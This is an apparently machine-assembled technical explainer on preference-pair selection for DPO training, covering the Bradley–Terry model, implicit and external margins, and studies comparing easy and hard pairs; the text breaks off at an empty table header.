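# Choosing and sampling preference pairs for training language models

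## What is a preference pair, and how does a model learn from it?

Preference learning is a stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. It usually comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) observes that preference judgements are often easier to collect than expert answers.

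A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float?" One response explains that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. The other claims that ice floats because cold things rise. An annotator marks the first response as better, and the dataset stores that label with the prompt and both responses. The label records only which response the annotator judged better, not by how much, so a rejected response may still be good.

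The annotator may be a person. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the usual arrangement, in which a crowdworker sees a prompt with two model-written responses and labels the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the task. People are slow and expensive, so models now do much of the labelling. A reward model gives each response a numerical score, and the response with the higher score becomes the chosen one. A judge, usually a strong language model, compares the responses or grades them against written criteria. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, notes that most popular preference datasets now use ratings from a frontier model. He also warns that judges such as GPT-4 favour long answers and answers that resemble their own, so the chosen responses in these datasets tend to share that style.

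### From comparisons to a loss

To learn from labels of this kind one needs an assumption about how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number standing for its quality, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

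If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Labels are therefore assumed to be noisy, especially when the two rewards are close. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites earlier evidence that the accuracy of preference models with between $10^8$ and $10^{10}$ parameters roughly follows this curve of probability against reward difference.

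The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. The language model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, a probability distribution over responses with parameters $\theta$. A frozen copy from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as an anchor. The objective is

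$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

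This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to find. For a single prompt, write out the divergence, change the sign and divide by $\beta$. The task becomes to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-r/\beta$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

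where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The last term does not involve $\pi$, and a divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments coincide. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The formula reweights the reference model's probabilities. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the better one gets 73% of their combined probability at $\beta=1$ and over 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$. But if a response has a reference probability of one in a thousand and a reward 2 above all the alternatives, its probability rises only to about 0.7% at $\beta=1$. Responses that are rare under the reference model therefore stay rare unless their reward is very high or $\beta$ is small.

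As it stands the formula is of little practical use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets round the sum by turning the formula inside out. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\Big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big].$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and ask for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely. With $\rho_\theta(x,y)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio of the two models on a response, the result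 is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Computing the loss requires no separate reward model and no sampling. It takes four numbers per pair, the log-probability of each response under each of the two models. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y)$ serves as the reward and is called the implicit reward. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) explains that comparisons within a prompt determine the reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt. Only differences within a prompt are therefore meaningful, so an implicit reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first answer is better.

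### What one update does

Write $m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for that difference, the implicit margin. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Each gradient descent step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the implicit margin, weights the step more heavily the more wrongly the policy ranks the pair. At a margin of −2, where the policy has the order backwards, the weight is about 0.88. It falls to 0.50 at a margin of 0 and to about 0.12 at +2, where the policy already has the order right, so the backward pair counts roughly seven times as much as the correctly ordered one. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without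 this weighting can make the model degenerate.

At the first step, the policy and the reference model are usually the same network, so every implicit margin is zero and every pair has weight 0.50. Pairs begin to differ only after the policy has been updated. The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so it doesn't require the chosen response to become more probable. Because the same parameters determine both responses' probabilities, the margin can widen while the chosen response becomes less probable, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

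The weight is also computed as if the label were correct. If the annotator has marked the worse response as chosen and the policy ranks the two correctly, the pair receives a large weight, as if the policy had made a bad mistake. Detecting such a case requires a second opinion on the pair.

### Two kinds of margin

A pair's margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. For the external margin, the scores come from a reward model or judge outside the policy. For the implicit margin, each response's score is its log-ratio (its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model) multiplied by $\beta$. The implicit margin measures how far training has shifted the policy towards the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so it can be positive even when the policy is more likely to write the rejected response. For example, suppose the chosen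 response has log-probability −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model, and the rejected one has −35 and −33. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit margin is $0.1\times(2-(-2))=0.4$, but the policy would still produce the rejected response about 150 times as often as the chosen one.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two margins are equal at the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective, provided that the same reward defines both. Before training reaches that optimum, they can differ greatly. In one pair from the paper, the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's implicit margin was −5.5, so the policy had the order right. DPO would have given that pair a weight above 0.99 and trained the policy to prefer the incorrect answer.

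This is one pair, picked to illustrate a failure. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit and external margins across UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, and found them only weakly correlated. Pairs with a high implicit margin had external margins across the whole range, including some that were strongly negative. Implicit margins from two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, agreed closely. So knowing that a method selects pairs by "margin" is little help in predicting which ones it will keep unless we know which margin it uses, and part of the dispute over whether to train on large or small margins comes from confusing the two kinds.

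### Where the responses come from

Papers also often use "online" and "on-policy" interchangeably, but the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Training is online if the dataset receives fresh data during training, and offline if the dataset stays fixed. Responses are on-policy if the current policy generated them and off-policy if they came from another source, and all four combinations occur.

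| | The policy wrote the responses | Another source wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | One batch from the starting model; on-policy at the first step, less so after every update | A public dataset of other models' answers |
| Refreshed data | Online DPO (new pairs at every step) and iterative DPO (new pairs each round) | New answers from a stronger model in each round |

The top left cell is misleading. Rafailov and colleagues' outline of DPO belongs there because it samples pairs from the reference model before training. But they add that in practice one would rather reuse public data, whose responses come from another model. In that case, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses so that it at least assigns them reasonable probability.

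The source of the responses matters because the loss acts directly only on responses in the pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that a DPO step leaves the probability of a high-reward response unchanged if that response never appears in the comparisons. The theorem is an idealisation, since in a real network a step on one response also shifts the probabilities of similar ones, but any improvement in an absent response has to come from this spillover. Coverage is the extent to which the pairs include the responses that matter.

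### The data and the tests

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of a few datasets that recur throughout this literature. It has 63,967 prompts with four responses each, drawn from a pool of 17 models that includes both GPT-4 and small open models such as Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Later work often keeps the prompts but discards the responses. In one variant, Deng and colleagues sample five new answers from the model they are about to train and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Two papers that report results "on UltraFeedback" may therefore have trained on quite different responses.

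Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset (HH stands for "helpful and harmless") contains about 170,000 human-labeled dialogues, each ending in two alternative replies. It comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022). The preference data of *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, extend the UltraFeedback method. According to Lambert, some of the responses come from the model being trained and are mixed with a larger number from other models.

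The most common test is AlpacaEval 2. A judge model compares the trained model's answers with those of a baseline, and the share of wins is the win rate. Judges favour longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with the instruction, the model and the difference in length as inputs, and removing the effect of length from the win rate. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. Length still has some effect on the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length, a spread as large as many of the gains reported in papers on data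 selection.

A judge's win rate is a proxy for what people would prefer, and it can be sensitive to the wording of the judge's prompt. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred DPO's to those of a reinforcement-learning baseline 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% when it did not, so the wording changed which method came out ahead. On single comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 67 to 70% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%). Because a judge's prompt can change the result, small differences in win rate deserve some suspicion, especially when the judge that labelled the training pairs also evaluates the trained model.

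### Selecting pairs and sampling them

Anyone who trains a model this way must decide which pairs to include in the loss. When a pool of responses already exists, this means selecting pairs from it. Sixteen responses to one prompt are cheap to generate, but they make 120 possible pairs, and human labels are expensive. Han and colleagues formalise the problem as choosing a distribution $D$ over the possible pairs. From $D$, $n$ pairs are drawn and labelled, and training on them gives a policy $\hat\pi_n(D)$. The goal is to find the $D$ that maximises the expected value of $J(\hat\pi_n(D))$, where $J$ is the KL-regularised objective above with the true reward in it. Nobody can observe that reward directly, so practical rules use substitutes such as the margins. The same question arises when the pairs are already labelled and the aim is to drop those that waste computation or mislead the model.

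Sampling pairs from the policy being trained differs from choosing them from a fixed pool, because each update to the policy changes the distribution that produces the next pairs. In 2022, Bai and colleagues handled this by updating their preference models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. With an automatic judge, the interval can shrink to a single training step. The training algorithm then has to specify how to draw the two responses and how recent the model that writes them must be.

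## Should training keep the easy pairs or the hard ones?

When preference pairs are already labeled and only some will be used for training, most selection methods rank them by difficulty, usually measured by the margin between the two responses' scores. A pair is easy if the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and hard if the two score about the same or the rejected one scores higher. Researchers have reported good results from keeping only the hard pairs, only the easy pairs, or only those in the middle, sometimes on the same dataset.

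### Why small margins look valuable

The case for hard pairs starts from the DPO gradient, which weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's implicit reward margin. A pair with a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.018, about one twenty-eighth of the weight at zero, so training on it changes the model little. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) bases a selection rule on this fact and also restates it in terms of information. If $p=\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the label, the entropy $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is highest at $p=1/2$, so the labels of pairs with a margin of zero carry the most information.

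Their rule computes the implicit margin of every pair in the dataset, using a model that has already gone through preference training and its checkpoint from before that stage. It then keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. The model used to compute the margins, called the selector, is usually not the model to be trained. In the main experiments, the selector was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The selected pairs were used to train a Tulu 3 model of the same size with DPO, and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as a reward model. After DPO, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

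| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human labels) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Training on the hardest tenth of pairs beat training on a random tenth by about one point each time. For reward models, it beat random selection by one to four points, but training on all the pairs gave better overall accuracy on three of the four datasets. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 84% with all pairs to 61% with the hardest tenth.

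The gradient argument fits this procedure only loosely, because at the first step of the target model's training every pair has the same weight, whatever the selector's margins were. The method can work only if roughly the same pairs are hard for both models. Qi and colleagues offer some evidence of this. When they replaced the Llama selector with a Gemma 2 or Tulu 3 one, the resulting reward model's accuracy fell by only about one point.

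A more serious problem is that the weight is even larger for negative margins. Qi and colleagues exclude negative margins from their derivation as inverted preferences, but their rule sorts by signed value and so takes the most negative pairs first. If more than a tenth of a dataset has negative margins, the selector ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label in every pair it keeps. These pairs are worth having when the selector is wrong, but the weight is just as large when the label is wrong.

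### How often the label is wrong

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator mislabels a pair with a true reward gap of 0.5 about 38% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 3 about 5% of the time. This risk and the gradient weight can go into one formula. Let $g$ be the true gap and $m$ the policy's implicit margin, both counted in favour of the truly better response. With probability $\sigma(g)$ the label is right, and the update favours the better response with weight $\sigma(-m)$. With probability $\sigma(-g)$ the label is wrong, and the update favours the worse response with weight $\sigma(m)$. Leaving aside $\beta$ and the size of the gradients, the average push towards the better response is

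$$\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-m)-\sigma(-g)\,\sigma(m)=\sigma(g)-\sigma(m).$$

At the start of training, where $m=0$, this comes to 0.12 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.45 for a gap of 3. Both pairs have the same weight, but the one with the wide gap moves the policy almost four times as far in the right direction on average, because right and wrong labels largely cancel out when the gap is narrow. This average push shrinks to zero as the policy's margin approaches the true gap. Under this model, the most useful pair has a wide true gap and a policy margin that is still small, so a rule based on one margin checks only one of the two conditions. The alignment-potential score of Huang and colleagues uses both margins. It measures how far the policy's current implicit margin is from the external one, which stands in for the true gap.

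In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) rescored five public DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the chosen response got the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because a syntax error or a missing feature is easy to spot. A disagreement isn't necessarily a labelling error, since reward models also make mistakes. If the labels and the reward model erred equally often and independently of each other, agreement of 70 to 80% would put the error rate of each at roughly 11 to 18%. That estimate is crude, but it is a reason for concern about any selection rule that seeks out pairs that contradict their labels.

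Djuhera and colleagues got better results by filtering on reward, prompt quality and task type together than by filtering on reward or prompt quality alone. Their mixture, UltraMix, draws on all five datasets and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, but outperforms it on key benchmarks.

A label can also be right overall but wrong in part. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) consider a prompt with six constraints, A to F. One response satisfies A, B, C and D, and the other satisfies D, E and F. The first wins four to three, but training on the pair also teaches the model to violate E and F. They therefore rewrite the prompt to reverse the constraints that the chosen response fails, so that "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". The chosen response then satisfies all six constraints and the rejected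 one only D, which widens the difference from one constraint to five. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method averaged 67.1 on SysBench, a test of multi-turn instruction following, compared with 62.5 for ordinary DPO. In data like these, two responses with similar total scores can still differ on most of the constraints.

### Keeping the pairs that other models can predict

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for training on easy pairs, without using an external scorer. To test whether difficulty is stable, they trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten subsets of the data each, for 40 runs in total. In each run, they recorded the step after which the model reliably ranked each of 300 held-out pairs correctly. The models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run. Because tracking every pair at every step takes a lot of computation,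 their method, Selective DPO, instead uses validation loss, which is the DPO loss on a pair that the model has not trained on. Averaged over runs, validation loss correlated with the learning step at 0.92 to 0.93.

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train one model with DPO on each half.
2. Do this three times with different splits, which gives six models.
3. Compute each pair's loss under the three models that did not train on it, and take the average.
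4. Rank the pairs by this average, keep those with the lowest loss (the lower half, for UltraFeedback), and train a fresh copy of the model on them from easiest to hardest.

A low loss means that a model can predict the pair's label from what it learned on other pairs in the dataset. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which falls as the implicit margin $m$ rises. By keeping low-loss pairs, Selective DPO therefore keeps those with the largest implicit margins, which Qi and colleagues' rule discards.

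On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate rose from 12.5 to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5 to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. The paper's headline gain of 9 to 16% comes from these raw figures. After correction for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours longer responses. The benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as in sequence. The method also requires six runs on half the data before the final training begins, which adds as much computation as three passes over the full dataset.

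Gao and colleagues tested several explanations for why hard pairs do harm, using Mistral-7B and a dataset of 7,000 pairs. If wrong labels were the cause, reversing the labels of the hardest 40% should have helped, but performance still fell. Mixing random pairs into every batch, in case the model was forgetting the easy ones, made no difference, and neither did raising or lowering the learning rate. They conclude that hard pairs exceed the model's capacity, and support this by comparing three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The share of the data that gave the best result rose from 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters to 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion.

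The label test can miss many errors, because reversing a group of labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the labels were wrong. A group with 40% wrong labels is well worth dropping, but reversing them all would leave 60% wrong. In the paper's case study, Gao and colleagues judge two of the three pairs with the highest validation loss to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation, but the chosen response adds a long description of a ferry route while the rejected one only punctuates the text. Pairs around the 60th percentile are correctly labelled, but their tasks include adding very large numbers and translating Japanese into Filipino. Validation loss therefore appears to put difficult pairs in the middle of the ranking and many bad labels at the high-loss end.

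The results by model size are better evidence for capacity, because the number of wrong labels in a dataset doesn't depend on which model trains on it. But they come from one small dataset, and each optimum is the peak of a parabola fitted to ten runs. A larger model might also rank the mislabelled pairs more accurately, and so could keep more of the rest.

Dropping hard pairs can also hurt performance. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the low score under Selective DPO partly to the loss of mathematical pairs and partly to the model's answers no longer following the required format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models scored 1 to 6 points lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO.

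### Close pairs and backward pairs

A "hard" pair can be one whose responses are nearly equal or one whose margin contradicts its label. Deng and colleagues tested the two kinds separately. From each of three datasets, including TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), they selected the 2,000 pairs with the highest margins, 2,000 with margins near zero and the 2,000 with the most negative margins. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on each subset, and GPT-4 judged the results.

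| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| External margin: highest | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin: near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External margin: most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin: highest | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
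| Both margins combined (BeeS) | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, though sometimes by only three or four points, a small gap on 400 test prompts. Pairs with the most negative margins did far worse. High-margin pairs beat random pairs in four of the six comparisons. The exceptions were on TL;DR, where pairs with the highest implicit margins did worse than random, and on HH-RLHF, where pairs chosen by the external reward model did no better than random. Relying on one source of margins is therefore risky.

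During training, loss on the pairs with the most negative margins fell about as quickly as loss on those with the highest margins, and only the pairs with near-zero margins remained hard to fit. This counts against the view that the pairs ranked most difficult are beyond a small model's capacity. The model learned the backward pairs easily and became worse as a result.

Deng and colleagues explain the value of wide margins by an effect they call parameter shrinkage. They assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and that the label depends on the true gap between two responses' rewards plus a random error. Fitting a model to such labels pulls the estimated weights towards zero. For example, a true gap of 2 would give correct labels 88% of the time without the error. If the error is +2 or −2 with equal probability, the gap becomes 4 or 0. Labels are correct 98% of the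 time in the first case and 50% in the second, which averages to 74%. Fitting a model to these labels gives an estimated gap of about 1.05, roughly half the true value. As the error grows without limit, the labels approach coin tosses and the best estimate of every weight approaches zero.

Selecting pairs with a wide observed margin biases the estimate the other way. Errors rarely reverse the labels of such pairs, and the errors they do contain tend to favour the label, because those errors helped widen the observed margin. The weights therefore come out too large, which offsets the shrinkage, but the two biases are not guaranteed to cancel. Deng and colleagues note that if the selected pairs are perfectly separable, training can keep increasing the weights without limit. Training therefore still needs early stopping or regularisation.

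Their method, BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection), combines several margins so that one low value can pull a pair down the ranking. It trains a small model on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs to obtain implicit margins and takes external margins from a reward model. It then clips each margin to a fixed range and rescales it to a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the label is right. Assuming that the $K$ sources are independent given the true preference, it computes

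$$P=\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{K}p_i}{\prod_{i=1}^{K}p_i+\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)}.$$

If two sources both score a pair at 0.9, its combined value is 0.99. If one of the scores drops to 0.5, the combined value is 0.9, and if it drops to 0.1, the combined value is 0.5. Training uses the pairs with the highest combined values.

Llama-3-8B trained on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs selected by BeeS, about a tenth of the dataset, reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.3% for the full set and 12.3% for a random tenth. Selecting by implicit margin alone gave 19.3%, so combining the sources added almost nothing there, but it added a great deal on TL;DR (see the table). Deng and colleagues also applied the filter to iterative DPO, where keeping 5,000 of 20,000 pairs in each of three rounds raised the final length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3%.

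### Does a pair's value depend on the model?

The methods so far put pairs on a scale from easy to hard and cut it somewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, ask how much each pair helps a particular model. The direct way to find out would be to train with and without the pair and compare results on validation data, but that requires a separate training run for every pair. An influence function approximates the answer from gradients. In its simplest form it is the inner product of the pair's gradient with the average gradient on the validation set. For DPO this becomes

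$$\mathrm{IF}(d)\approx\beta\,\sigma(-m_d)\,\big\langle v,\;g_w-g_l\big\rangle,$$

where $m_d$ is the pair's implicit margin, $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of its chosen and rejected responses, and $v$ is the corresponding weighted difference averaged over the validation pairs.

The argument for hard pairs is based on the weight in the first factor and leaves out the inner product. The inner product is positive when the update improves the fit to the validation pairs and negative when it worsens the fit, as it will for many wrongly labeled pairs. When it is negative, a larger weight does more harm. If the two responses are nearly identical, $g_w-g_l$ may be so small that the pair has little influence at any weight.

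Zhang and colleagues found that training worked best on pairs with medium influence rather than the highest. They scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs using models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. With the lowest third, the loss on test pairs rose and the average margin fell below zero. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose while the average margin kept growing, a sign that the model was widening the margins of a few pairs while narrowing those of many others. They argue that validation labels are subjective too, so very high scores partly reflect a fit to the quirks of one validation set. They discard both ends and call the result a truncated influence function.

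Computing exact scores took ten hours for the 1-billion-parameter model, even with 5,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues replace them with two quantities that are faster to compute. LossDiff is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a second model trained on the validation pairs, so it is large when training on the validation pairs makes this pair easier to predict. The other is the implicit reward margin (IRM) under the current model. In the examples they highlight, the correlation with influence reaches 0.77 for LossDiff and 0.67 for IRM. The combination, LossDiff-IRM, matches the selection made with exact scores better than either alone, and takes about five minutes on the same 5,000 pairs. Across several model families, benchmarks and training methods, they report an average win-rate gain of 13.58% over training on all the data, using 50 to 64% of the pairs.

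They also report that a pair that helps one model can harm another. This seems to conflict with the stable learning order that Gao and colleagues found, and with the close agreement between selectors in Qi and colleagues' work. Separating the difficulty ranking from the cut-off resolves part of the conflict. Two pairs can have the same order of difficulty for two models even if only the larger model benefits from either pair, as the Qwen results suggest. Gao and colleagues also found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained somewhat less from a ranking made by a 3-billion-parameter model than from its own. It therefore looks fairly safe to use another model's ranking, but not its cut-off.

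### What each study means by difficulty

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to isolate difficulty from the factors that usually vary with it. They assumed access to an oracle, a reward model whose scores are treated as the truth, and defined difficulty by the gap between the two responses' scores, with wider gaps making pairs easier. They compared easy and hard data for training reward models, for DPO and for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt. Easier pairs gave better results in all three settings, especially with smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth as much training. Using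 an oracle removes doubt about who measured the gap, but the preferred response may also be better in pairs with a wide gap, which could explain some of the benefit.

The five studies measure different things.

| Study | Measure | What computes it | Models trained | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit margin, with its sign | An aligned 8B model, separate from the target | Tulu 3 8B for DPO, Gemma 2 2B as reward model | Lowest 10% |
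| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | Six copies of the target, each trained on half the data | Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, 3B to 14B | Lowest 50% on UltraFeedback |
| Deng and colleagues | External and implicit margins combined | An 8B reward model and a 3B model trained on 2,000 of the pairs | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 3B to 14B | Highest 10%, or 2,000 pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Estimated influence on validation data | The target and a second model trained on validation pairs | Several families | 50 to 64% |
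| Wibisono and colleagues | True reward gap | An oracle reward model | Smaller and larger base models | Widest gaps, such as the top 20% |

These definitions explain much of the disagreement. External and implicit margins are only weakly correlated, so a pair can have a wide external margin and a small implicit one. Such a pair counts as easy in one study and hard in another, and by the formula above it is the most valuable kind. The oracle result therefore doesn't directly contradict a rule based on implicit margins. The share of data kept matters too. Qi and colleagues include a baseline that they attribute to Gao and colleagues, and it does worse than random selection on three of their four datasets. But they ran it at 10% of the data, whereas Selective DPO normally keeps half or more, and Gao and colleagues found that keeping too small a share of easy pairs hurts performance. In describing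 the baseline, Qi and colleagues also mention reward-model uncertainty, which Selective DPO doesn't use.

Two results on UltraFeedback still conflict. Qi and colleagues kept the tenth of pairs with the lowest implicit margins and did slightly better than random selection. Deng and colleagues kept the 2,000 pairs with the lowest implicit margins, about 3% of the dataset, and their win rate fell from 83% to 37%. Both papers rank pairs by what they call the implicit margin, sign included. The smaller subset is more extreme and the target models differ, but the selector may matter most. Deng and colleagues' selector had trained on a sample of UltraFeedback, so a strongly negative margin meant that a pair contradicted the rest of the dataset. Qi and colleagues' selector had already gone through preference training elsewhere, so a negative margin may have meant only that its earlier training favoured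 different answers. They tried other selectors, but all three had finished preference training before they were used on this dataset. A direct test would keep the target model, the dataset and the share of pairs fixed, and replace such a selector with a small model trained on a sample of the same pairs. For now, the evidence for dropping strongly negative pairs is stronger than the evidence for seeking them out, because the harm Deng and colleagues measured was large and appeared on all three datasets, while the gain Qi and colleagues found was about one point.

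## Which matters more, a good chosen response or a large gap?

Ranking pairs by margin ignores how good the responses are. A pair scored 9 and 7 out of 10 has the same margin as one scored 4 and 2, though only the first contains an answer worth imitating. Two papers from 2025 studied how much this matters, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues trained a model on chosen responses from a model about as good as itself, and matched the results of a recipe that uses much stronger models. The main experiments in both papers start from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

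The gap is the external margin, the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, so an experiment can't change one of these three numbers without changing at least one of the others. Improving the chosen response widens the gap if the rejected response stays fixed, and keeping the gap fixed requires improving the rejected response as well.

### Five grades of response

Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations. For each prompt they gathered responses from several sources, scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and kept five, graded best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO on pairs with different combinations of grades. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model's win rate was 12.7%.

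| Chosen / rejected | Chosen score (UltraFeedback) | Gap (UltraFeedback) | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
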